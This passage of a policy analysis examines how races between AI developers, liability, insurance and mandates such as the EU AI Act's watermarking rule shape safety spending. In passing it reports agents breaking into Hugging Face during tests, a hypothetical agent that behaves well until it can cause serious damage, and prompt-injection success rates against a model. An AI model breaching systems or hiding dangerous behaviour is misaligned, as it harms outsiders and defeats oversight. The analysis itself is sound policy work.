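where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly cost of waiting (0.25 percent), κ is the strength of the advantage from arriving early, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. With three companies, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the formula gives 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percentage points. That is 33 times what the common rule requires. The 0.75 is three times the cost of waiting because each company counts only its own third of the loss. The contest supplies the other 7.5. Under a common rule it adds nothing, since all the companies arrive together and none can gain a lead.

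| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule may delay arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

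The figures in the first row are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which based them on its own judgment. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend 50 percent of their computing power on research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to make companies race this fast, but not whether real companies do so or whether the contest is the reason. If the takeoff period were shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest would make the companies spend 50 percent on research.

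The results also change with the assumed danger. If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 at the higher level of danger. The relative importance of the two incentives changes too. Because each strengthens the other, their shares of the gap between racing and the common rule depend on which one Gan removes first. At the higher level of danger, the contest accounts for 91 percent of the gap if Gan removes it first and 39 percent if he removes it second, an average of 65 percent. At the lower level, the average is 44 percent.

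The 69-month figure is not a recommended timetable. Spending 0.06 percent of computing power on capability research is close to a pause, which looks attractive here partly because the calculation leaves out what customers would gain from better models in the meantime. It also leaves out harm to everyone outside the three companies, which would be a reason to go even slower. The benefit of waiting comes entirely from safety research. If that research produced no useful knowledge, a slower takeoff would only expose people to danger for longer, and even a common rule would not slow the companies down.

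Better safety research helps more in this model than in the worked example. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the companies kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Instead, they raise capability research from 50 to 61 percent of their computing power, so the chance falls only to 66 percent. Across the larger improvements that Gan tried, the faster race cancelled between 26 and 34 percent of the gain. Doubling the productivity of safety research would lower the chance of catastrophe to 44 percent, still far above the 6 percent under a common rule with ordinary research. Two firms may also keep racing in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), even when safety advances almost as fast as they can develop the technology.

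If one company alone cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of what the common rule achieves. On these figures, a pause by one company would make the world safer, which Anthropic's Jared Kaplan has doubted, but much less so than a pause by all three. If leadership is worth less compared with what every surviving company keeps, the rivals may respond to a small slowdown by speeding up.

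Gan also considers a world in which every company publishes its capability research immediately. No company could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real companies publish late and keep some of their work private, so some competition would remain. The model also leaves out foreign competitors, who could use the published research too.

### The number of competitors

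The worked example becomes more dangerous as firms join. A single firm has no competitors, so it takes no risk. With two firms, each chooses a 33 percent risk of causing a disaster. With three, each chooses 40 percent, and with four, 43 percent. Each firm's risk rises slowly after the second firm joins, but every additional firm can also cause a disaster of its own. The chance of at least one disaster therefore rises from 56 percent with two firms to 78 percent with three and 89 percent with four.

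In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different model, in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

They also identify a critical number of firms above which the danger is so great that a firm can expect, on average, to lose rather than benefit from achieving AGI. The firm races anyway because, as Dziuda explains in a summary from the University of Chicago's policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), a catastrophe would hurt it whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why some company leaders warn about advanced AI while spending billions of dollars to build it. It also gives them a reason to ask for regulation besides shutting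 out small competitors, since a common rule would free them from having to keep up.

In this model, extra money or computing power always speeds up development. It can lower the risk when there are few firms, because each can put more into safety as well, but it raises the risk when there are many. Restricting computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with only a few developers.

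Polborn, who co-wrote that paper, had earlier found that adding competitors has the opposite effect. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who compete through an unsafe activity without knowing how much of it will cause a disaster for them all. In this model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes the race less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can last. If this model is closer to the truth, persuading the least careful developer to slow down would do more good than reducing the number of developers.

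Gan's calculations mostly support the view that more competitors mean more danger. Two companies spend 11 percent of their computing power on capability research and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent, while four or five companies spend 95 percent and the chance is 81 percent. These figures assume that the industry's total danger at a given research share stays the same however many companies there are. If each company instead adds a fixed amount of danger, companies may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in every case with up to five companies. In all the models, moving from one developer to two creates the race, but the effect of a third or fourth differs between them, so they are a weak basis for deciding how many AI companies there should be.

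### An experiment on falling behind

Mathematical models assume that companies calculate their best strategy. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. The researchers recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 who played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology.

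In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and paid more each round. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the points.

A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. For example, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 percent chance in the 60 percent group. A player who lost the race faced no setback and kept the smaller payments from each round.

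The last column below shows what each player would earn on average if both always chose Unsafe in a nine-round race, the expected length. If both always chose Safe, each would earn 59 points.

| Maximum chance of a setback | Players | Unsafe choices, from round two | Average earnings if both always choose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 61 points |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 27 points |
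| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 7 points |

In the 60 and 90 percent groups, two players who trusted each other to play safe would have earned far more than two who always took risks. Players still chose Unsafe more than half the time.

People played about as safely at 60 percent as at 90 percent, though Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted safer play at 90 percent. The difference was only 0.03 standard deviations. A separate test of willingness to gamble did not predict people's choices either, though the researchers had expected it to. Players in the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe more often, by about a third of a standard deviation. But 69 percent of that group came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. Once the researchers allowed for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between the groups were no longer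 statistically significant.

After seeing these results, the researchers looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people tended to follow their opponents' choices. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. Someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 70 percent of the time.

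The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out each player's first choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were estimated to be somewhat more likely to choose it again. In the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, the effects of the opponent's choice and of race position both narrowly missed significance.

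The game's rules may also have produced some of the effect. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could choose Unsafe at little risk and earn more in each round. A real developer that is losing a race can still cause an accident. Stafford and colleagues predict that a competitor that is far behind gives up, while one that is fairly close cuts corners if it strongly dislikes the idea of the leader winning.

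The game leaves out most of what makes AI development dangerous. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, while an AI catastrophe could harm rivals and people outside the industry. The players were also members of the public competing for a few pounds, without boards, regulators or a reputation to protect. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) ran the same game with AI models as players, extended it to up to five competitors, and found that adding competitors had no consistent effect. Some models could repeat the rules correctly but made mistakes about the state of the race, so their choices are a poor guide to how companies would behave.

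The experiment also cannot show how much competition contributes, because every player had a rival and the same prize. To measure that, researchers would need to compare these players with others who developed the technology alone or competed for a smaller prize. They would also need a version in which one player's disaster ruined both players.

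## When does liability or insurance make costly safety worth buying?

Liability makes a costly safety measure worth buying when the developer expects the people it harms to sue and win, and has enough money to pay them. Liability raises the developer's share of the harm, which is s in the adoption condition.

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) compares the two basic liability rules. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, which is much more common, it pays only if it took less care than the courts require. In theory, either rule leads to the right amount of care. Under strict liability, the injurer bears both the cost of its precautions and the expected harm, so it chooses the precautions that minimize the total. Under negligence, if the courts require those precautions, taking them is cheaper than paying for accidents.

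Under a negligence rule, a developer that has taken enough care pays nothing when an accident happens anyway, so it may release risky models more often than it would if it had to pay for the harm.

### The negligence formula

The usual formula for negligence comes from the Second Circuit's *United States et al. v. Carroll Towing Co., Inc., et al* (1947), a federal appeals case about a barge that sank in New York Harbor. The barge had broken loose and hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had left 21 hours earlier, so nobody noticed the leak. Judge Learned Hand held that the owner should have had someone on board during working hours, and reduced its compensation. He wrote that a precaution is owed when

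**B < P × L**

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. If a precaution only reduces the danger, P is the amount by which it lowers the probability.

A cheaper safety technique lowers B, the cost of precaution, so it can create a legal duty without new legislation. Anthropic's classifiers against weapons misuse are an example. Suppose a developer spends $400 million a year running a model, and the classifiers would prevent $50 million of expected harm. At the first version's 23.7 percent overhead, they would cost about $95 million, so leaving them out would not be negligent under the formula. At the successor's 1 percent, they would cost $4 million, and leaving them out would probably be negligent.

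Such a developer could not defend itself simply by showing that its competitors left the classifiers out too. In March 1928, two tugs each lost a coal barge in a gale off New Jersey. Their captains would have taken shelter if they had heard the radio forecasts, but neither tug had a working receiver. Only one company on that coast supplied its tugs with radios. Hand (1932) still held the tugs liable in *The T.J. Hooper*, reasoning that adequate receivers were available "at small cost" and that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device.

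When one developer adopts a safeguard, it can therefore put legal pressure on the others, because victims can cite the adoption as evidence that the safeguard was practical. This makes it less risky commercially to adopt a safeguard alone, since competitors save less by leaving it out. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that legislatures could strengthen this pressure. Under this proposal, a developer would owe extra damages, and its directors could be personally liable, if it caused a catastrophe that a precaution already in use at a comparable company would probably have prevented.

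But Hand also wrote that common practice is reasonable in most cases, and courts can judge a radio receiver more easily than a safeguard inside an AI model. A court that misjudges the risk may require too little care or frighten developers into spending too much on safety.

### Liability or regulation?

Courts usually act after an accident, while regulators can require precautions beforehand. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four considerations that help decide between them: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. By these criteria, liability works fairly well for harm from chatbots but badly for catastrophes.

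Liability leaves safety decisions to the company, which makes sense if the company understands the risk better than the government does. A chatbot developer, for example, has conversations and complaints that no regulator sees. Developers also know more than governments about how their models might contribute to a catastrophe, but nobody understands those risks well yet. Liability can also discourage developers from studying them. As Ramakrishnan points out, a company that investigates a danger creates records that a victim's lawyers can use to show it knew about the danger. The company may then owe punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish and deter.

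The two kinds of harm differ most clearly in whether a developer could pay for them. A developer worth billions of dollars can compensate a bereaved family, but compensating the victims of a pandemic would take more money than any developer has.

A developer is also more likely to escape a lawsuit after a catastrophe. A family may have a record of everything a chatbot told a user, though they must still prove that the chatbot caused the harm. After a biological attack, investigators might never learn that an AI model had helped. Courts can sometimes make up for missed lawsuits by raising damages in the cases that succeed, but this fails if the developer cannot pay them or if the disaster leaves no working courts.

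Administrative cost is the only consideration favouring liability for both. Courts act only after someone is hurt, while regulators have to inspect companies all the time. But Shavell cites estimates that lawsuits cost a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. For a catastrophe, the savings on inspections are also tiny compared with the possible loss.

Governments can combine liability with regulation. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) models a setting where regulators know too little about the risk and some injurers escape suit or cannot pay. Using both is generally best in that setting, because each covers some of the other's failures.

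### When the harm is larger than the company

Suppose a measure lowers the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which makes it worth $10 billion to society. A developer worth $1 trillion can lose at most that much, so the measure is worth at most $1 billion to its owners. If it costs $3 billion, they have no financial reason to buy it, although society would gain $7 billion. Higher damages would not change this, because the developer would already lose everything it had.

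The same limit removes the incentive to make a ruinous disaster less severe. In Noema, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Compensation would bankrupt the developer, which therefore has no financial reason to care whether even more people could die.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence handles this problem better than strict liability, because a developer can avoid paying by showing that it was careful. In one of his examples, a company with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion disaster and can choose from three safety programmes. The table shows the cost of each programme plus the company's own expected loss, assuming that courts judge its care correctly.

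| Safety programme | Programme cost | Chance of disaster | Company's total, strict liability | Company's total, negligence (advanced programme required) | Company's total, negligence (comprehensive programme required) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100m | $100m | $100m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m | $60m | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $50m | $75m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $200m | $200m |

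Under strict liability, the company chooses the basic programme. Negligence works better if courts require the advanced programme, because the company can spend $50 million and owe nothing after a disaster. But the comprehensive programme is best for society, with a total cost of $400 million including expected harm, compared with $1.05 billion for the advanced one. If courts require the comprehensive programme, the company goes back to the basic one and risks bankruptcy. So on Ramakrishnan's own figures, negligence gives the company too little incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, although he calls that incentive significant.

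Liability can even make a developer more reckless after a disaster. A developer that expects the court's judgment to bankrupt it has little left to lose, so it may race to build a more powerful system before the judgment, hoping to earn enough to survive.

### The lawsuits over minors' deaths

Lawsuits against chatbot companies are the best test so far of whether liability changes what AI developers do, because the damages are small enough for the companies to pay and the victims' families can sue.

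| When | Lawsuits | Safety measures and laws |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son | |
| December 2024 | | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers |
| May 2025 | A federal judge refuses to dismiss Garcia's case | |
| August 2025 | The family of Adam Raine, a teenager, sues OpenAI | OpenAI says it will introduce parental controls |
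| September 2025 | Another family sues Character.AI | OpenAI launches parental controls |
| October 2025 | | California passes a law on companion chatbots; Character.AI announces that it will end open-ended chats for under-18s |
| November 2025 | Seven more suits against OpenAI, not all about minors | Character.AI's age limit takes effect |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google agree to settle Garcia's case and four others | |

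The timing fits the idea that lawsuits made a difference. OpenAI launched parental controls about a month after the Raine family sued, and Character.AI introduced its first protections for teenagers within two months of Garcia's suit. Both companies acted before a court had ordered them to pay, so if liability was the reason, the prospect of damages was enough to prompt the changes.

Character.AI's age limit is more revealing than OpenAI's parental controls because it probably cost more. OpenAI could keep its teenage users, while Character.AI closed its main product to teenagers. It did so a year after the first suit and five months after the judge let that suit continue, when a large award had become more likely.

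Press coverage could explain much of the same timing. The deaths were widely reported, and parents who read about them might have stopped their children from using the products. Meta was not a defendant in any of these cases, but it announced parental controls for its AI characters in October 2025, after damaging reports about how its chatbots talked to children. This suggests that bad publicity can be enough to make a company act.

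The lawsuits produced some of that publicity, so the two explanations are hard to separate. The Raine family alleged that OpenAI had squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google product. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for its effects on users' mental health. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that litigation deters companies more by damaging their reputations than through the money they might have to pay.

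New laws explain the later measures better than the earlier ones. California's law, which lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots, was enacted in the same month that Character.AI announced its age limit. But OpenAI's parental controls and Character.AI's model for teenagers came before the law. Legislators were also responding to the deaths and the lawsuits, so the threat of legislation may have influenced those earlier measures.

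On this evidence, lawsuits probably sped up protections for minors, but nobody can say by how much. They came too late to protect the first victims, and waiting for harm and lawsuits to prompt corrections would be a terrible way to deal with catastrophic risks.

Negligence law leaves gaps even for chatbots, because it mostly covers physical injury, and a developer usually has no duty to avoid causing purely emotional or financial harm. If a chatbot has sexual conversations with a child and causes severe distress, or a negligently built sales agent defrauds a customer, the victim may have no claim for negligence. Ramakrishnan proposes extending the duty to cover AI behavior that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it. He would also let a jury treat an obvious malfunction, such as a model encouraging suicide, as evidence of negligence. Victims could then bring a case without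 paying experts to find the developer's exact mistake.

### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal a larger danger, so that developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face might be the kind of accident he has in mind, since agents that escape a test could do much more damage elsewhere.

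Suppose that releasing a model carries a 0.01 percent chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $1 billion. Suppose the release also has a 10 percent chance of causing a smaller accident that leads to a successful lawsuit. If the court awarded punitive damages of $10 billion, the developer's expected payment would also be $1 billion. A developer worth $1 trillion could pay those damages, so it would have a reason to take the catastrophe into account.

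Weil would also apply strict liability to dangerous AI systems and require developers to carry more insurance as their models become more capable. He was still presenting this combination in February 2026 (Harvard College, 2026). He has argued against treating liability as a stopgap until regulation arrives. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), he argues that liability's main advantage is that it deals directly with the harm developers impose on others.

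The plan depends on near misses being fairly common. If the chance of a smaller accident in the example were 0.05 percent instead of 10 percent, the damages would have to be $2 trillion, twice what the developer is worth. Weil accepts that his plan would not work well if developers expected few warnings before a catastrophe. This is part of his case for compulsory insurance, because an insurer might take a danger seriously even if the developer didn't.

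Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. A company could stop its agents from breaking into outside systems during tests, for example, but do nothing about an agent that behaves well until it has a chance to cause serious damage. Weil would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the best ways of preventing the smaller accident would also reduce the catastrophic risk. A court would need good evidence of that connection, which researchers may not have. Large penalties would also give companies more reason to hide near misses. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate or disclose harm, though he doubts this would fully solve the problem.

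American law is another obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they have no precedent for basing them on a disaster that did not happen. Weil thinks such damages are more likely to come through legislation.

Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability because a developer would pay for the harm its model caused without being paid for all the good it did. A model that finds software flaws can help criminals attack computers, but it can also help thousands of companies fix those flaws. If the developer had to pay for every attack, it might withhold a model that prevented more harm than it caused. Weil objects that under negligence, a victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take, which may be impossible if nobody knows how to make the system safe. Ramakrishnan thinks courts could find the decision to release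 such a system negligent, just as they can hold a drug company liable for selling a medicine too dangerous for anyone to use. He found no AI developer that had defended itself by claiming a model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

### When insurers demand precautions

Insurance can make safety profitable by turning a small chance of a huge payment into a regular bill. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $20 billion, and the chance of a claim for the full amount is 1 percent a year. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, the premium would be $200 million a year. A measure that halved the risk would cut the premium by $100 million a year, so it would be worth buying at $60 million.

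Insurance premiums can reward a safety measure only if the insurer can see whether the developer has taken it. Otherwise the premium stays the same, and moral hazard makes the developer less careful than it would be without insurance. Insurers can limit moral hazard by making the developer pay part of each claim, inspecting its safety work, or refusing cover until it meets certain standards.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* asks when these precautions outweigh the moral hazard. That depends on the customer, the risk, the insurer and the structure of the insurance market. Insurers have the least to add for small risks and for accidents that hurt a product's own buyers, because customers and courts already punish developers for those. They could do the most about catastrophes that harm outsiders, which developers tend to neglect, but standard policies typically exclude such losses.

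Insurers often have good reason to exclude AI catastrophes, because they cannot estimate the chance of one from past claims and a single event could bankrupt them. They have become more cautious about ordinary AI harm too. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability cover. An exclusion leaves a developer with the same incentive to improve safety as before, which is limited to what the company can afford to lose.

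Competition between insurers can also weaken their demands. Some have underpriced their policies to win customers, and others have encouraged companies to comply only on paper or hide information from the courts. Cristian Trout, who wrote the study, therefore doubts that the market will produce strong safety requirements without government intervention. He proposes compulsory catastrophe insurance for a few major developers, preferably from a single specialised insurer. This insurer could be a mutual, owned by its policyholders, which would give each developer a financial interest in the others' safety. Developers could not meet the requirement with a pure captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers, because the developer would still bear the risk.

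Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from a larger insurance market but did not fund the study.

Compulsory insurance still wouldn't bring the full cost of a catastrophe into the premium. The measure that lowers the chance of a $10 trillion loss by 0.1 percentage points would cut the premium on a $20 billion policy by only $20 million, although its benefit to society is $10 billion. The insurer's power to refuse cover could matter much more than the discount. If a developer could not legally release a model without insurance, an insurer could demand the $3 billion measure, and the developer would have to buy it or give up the release. However, the insurer would lose no more than $20 billion in a catastrophe, so it too would have less reason to insist on the measure than society does.

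## When do mandates and subsidies get costly safety adopted?

A mandate can get developers to adopt a costly safety measure when each holds back mainly because it fears losing customers to a rival. Text watermarking is the clearest case so far in AI. OpenAI had a working watermark by 2023 but didn't start marking ChatGPT's text until autumn 2026, as a European deadline approached.

### Watermarks in AI text

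A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's choice of words. A language model writes one word at a time, and when several words would work equally well, it picks one at random. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a method in which a secret key and the preceding few words determine the pick instead. Anyone with the key can later check whether the words in a text fit the choices the key would have produced.

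Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts. Suppose, as a simplification, that ordinary text matches the key in half of these free choices and watermarked text in three quarters. Over 100 choices, ordinary text would average 50 matches and exceed 65 about once in a thousand texts, while watermarked text would average 75. Over 16 choices, the averages would be 8 and 12, and ordinary text would reach 12 about 4 percent of the time. Where only one word is right, as in the answer to a sum, the watermark can't be added because there is no free choice.

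OpenAI's watermarking tool had been ready for about a year by August 2024, according to The Decoder's (2024) summary of a Wall Street Journal report. In a survey OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, people worldwide supported AI detection by four to one. But when OpenAI asked ChatGPT users about a watermark that a rival did not have, nearly a third said it would put them off using ChatGPT, the Journal reported. Their answers therefore measured the business OpenAI might lose by acting alone.

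OpenAI gave other reasons in public. In an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online*, it wrote that anyone could defeat the watermark by having another model reword the text. It also worried about stigma for people who use AI to write in a second language. Even with a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, a university that checked 50,000 essays would wrongly flag 50. These are real drawbacks, and the surveys don't show how much each reason mattered to OpenAI.

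Almost all of a watermark's cost to a developer comes from losing customers. Anthropic says a watermark adds no tokens (the word fragments that models process and customers pay for) and has a negligible effect on speed. When Google DeepMind watermarked some of Gemini's answers, users' ratings did not change significantly. Better technology can't prevent the loss of customers, because some don't want anyone to know they used AI, and a more reliable watermark would put them off more.

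### What developers did when the law required marks

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them. It has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026, and to older ones since December 2. Violators can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Three percent of the roughly $33 billion that Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion. California's marking law, SB 942, took effect in the same week of August but covers images, video and audio, not text.

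| Developer | Text it marks | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Output of models launched since August 2, with older models to follow | Worldwide |
| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex output | EU |
| OpenAI | Output of some models sold to other businesses, if the customer turns marking on | Worldwide |
| Google | Most of its AI-generated text | Not only in the EU |

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they added text watermarks to comply with the AI Act. Companies sometimes credit a law for things they would have done anyway, but the explanation is convincing in OpenAI's case because it watermarks text, which its users had objected to, only where the Act applies. It has also watermarked images from ChatGPT since May 2026 and audio since July, and *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) doesn't describe either measure as limited to Europe.

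Anthropic went further because it had no lasting way to limit the watermark by region, so a European rule changed the product Americans use. If customers dislike watermarks as much as OpenAI's survey suggested, Anthropic should be losing some customers outside Europe. Its sales there would be a useful test.

Google is the exception, because it adopted watermarking without waiting for its rivals. Information Age reported that Google was already watermarking most of its generated text when Anthropic announced its plans. Google may have had less to lose from watermarking, since it earns most of its money from advertising, and its search engine could benefit from recognising AI text.

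OpenAI's text watermarking system, textGrain, recognised about 80 percent of 200-token passages and 95 percent of passages twice as long, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there's a catch*. Editing easily damages the watermark. In one test, replacing a tenth of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92 to 66 percent, and replacing a quarter cut it to 17 percent.

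TechRadar's *ChatGPT will soon start secretly watermarking its answers* calls OpenAI's watermarking a box-ticking exercise, partly because the public cannot use the detector. OpenAI gave access first to approved researchers and expert organisations, and Anthropic offers its detector privately to eligible organisations such as regulators and the media. Gameblog's *L'Europe impose mercredi deux règles aux IA comme ChatGPT et Claude* (2026) reports that Google has a public detector, but that no tool could read every company's marks in December. So the law has produced marks much faster than ways for readers to use them. It may still help catch people who post AI text in bulk without editing it.

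Enforcement is also uncertain, and a large fine has little effect on a company that doesn't expect to be checked. Sweden's telecoms regulator is responsible for checking the marks only until December 31, 2026. The agency that replaces it has no instructions to supervise the AI Act, according to Dagens PS's *2 december* (2026).

### What made factories cut pollution

Research on pollution suggests which kinds of measure need legal pressure. *End-of-pipe or cleaner production?* (Frondel, Horbach and Rennings, 2007) compares two ways of cutting pollution, using a survey of more than 4,000 manufacturing plants in Canada, France, Germany, Hungary, Japan, Norway and the United States. End-of-pipe equipment, such as a filter on a chimney, catches pollution after the plant has produced it. A cleaner process produces less pollution, often by using less energy or material.

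Of the plants that had invested, 76.8 percent said they had mainly chosen cleaner processes, ranging from 57.5 percent in Germany to 86.5 percent in Japan. Frondel and colleagues then used a multinomial logit model to estimate how each feature of a plant and its surroundings was related to the odds of its choosing one option over the others. Plants that wanted to save costs tended towards cleaner processes, while regulation and strict environmental policy were associated with choosing end-of-pipe equipment.

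In AI, RLHF resembles a cleaner process because it changed how developers make models and improved the product, and developers adopted it without being required to by law. A watermark resembles the chimney filter. Anthropic's watermark acts only when the model picks its next word (InfoQ, 2026) and leaves the model itself unchanged. Classifiers that block questions about weapons also work outside the finished model. If the comparison holds, laws will lead developers to add filters, watermarks and monitoring sooner than to make the models themselves safer.

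The comparison has limits. The survey recorded managers' own accounts at a single point in time, so it cannot show that regulation caused the choice of equipment. Some pollution rules more or less dictated a filter, so the result may reflect those rules more than regulation in general. Factories could also buy equipment that engineers had already tested, and inspectors could measure chimney emissions. No proven device exists for keeping a very capable AI system under control, so a law cannot make developers install one.

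### What the frontier laws require

Laws aimed at the most capable models mostly require developers to explain what they are doing. The table compares the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" with those in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models.

| Type of duty | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Technical documentation, a public summary of training data, reports of serious incidents | A published safety framework, a report with each new model, reports of critical incidents |
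| Auditing | Developers must evaluate their models; the Act itself requires no routine outside audit | No required audit; large developers must describe how they use outside assessors |
| Safeguards | Developers must reduce systemic risks and secure the model, but the Act sets no numerical standard | Large developers must follow the framework they wrote |

New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under California's ordinary rule.

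SB 53 makes a developer's published promises enforceable, unlike OpenAI's earlier promise of computing power for safety research, which the company failed to keep. But the developer writes the promises itself, and it can weaken them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A cautious company that promises a lot therefore takes on more legal risk than one that promises little.

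Evidence that these laws have changed behaviour is strongest for disclosure. OpenAI says that it publishes summaries of its training data "in accordance with our obligations" under the AI Act, and Anthropic publishes one for Claude Opus 5. Such summaries may help copyright holders and researchers, but they don't make a model less dangerous.

There is less evidence that these rules have led developers to adopt safeguards. The EU duties and SB 53 already applied when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and OpenAI paused training only afterwards. That is not a fair test of the EU's rules, because the European Commission could not fine developers for breaking them until August. Disclosure may also work slowly, by giving regulators and courts a record to use later.

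The EU's AI Office told developers in July that they could use clauses such as the competition exception in OpenAI's safety policy only in exceptional circumstances and with proper evidence, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). If the office enforces that view, competition from the least careful developer will be less likely to lower other developers' standards in Europe.

### Rules about methods and rules about results

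A legislature can tell developers which method to use, or it can require a result and let them choose how to achieve it. Article 50 takes the second approach, since it requires marks that software can detect but doesn't specify a technique. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) compares five techniques, including watermarks, metadata and logs of what a model has written. Because developers can choose, OpenAI was able to develop textGrain instead of using Google's method.

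The freedom leaves it unclear what is good enough. If the EU required detectors to recognise 80 percent of texts after someone had replaced a tenth of the words, textGrain would fail on its published figures, and OpenAI would have to improve it. Without such a threshold, a company can comply with a weak mark and has little reason to spend more.

The EU partly fills this gap with a voluntary code of practice, which about 190 organisations had signed by August. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) explains that signatories can rely on the code's measures to show that they comply, while other companies have to prove that their own methods meet the law. The code calls for watermarks in all but very short texts and generally for two kinds of mark in other material. It gives developers more certainty, but companies that follow it may stop looking for better methods.

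Regulators cannot judge protections against catastrophic risks by counting catastrophes, because they hope none will ever happen, so they would need to measure something else. For prompt injection, for example, a rule could allow successful attacks in no more than 5 of Anthropic's 40 test scenarios. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 13 scenarios without the company's filters and in 4 with them, so Anthropic would have to keep the filters, but it could remove them if a later model passed without them. Developers might train their models for that particular test, so evaluators would have to keep changing the attacks.

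Governments may not have the staff to check AI systems themselves. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield's *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) proposes that governments set targets and license private regulators to enforce them. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete to find cheaper and better ways of checking AI systems. The government would supervise the regulators and withdraw the licence of any that failed to meet its targets.

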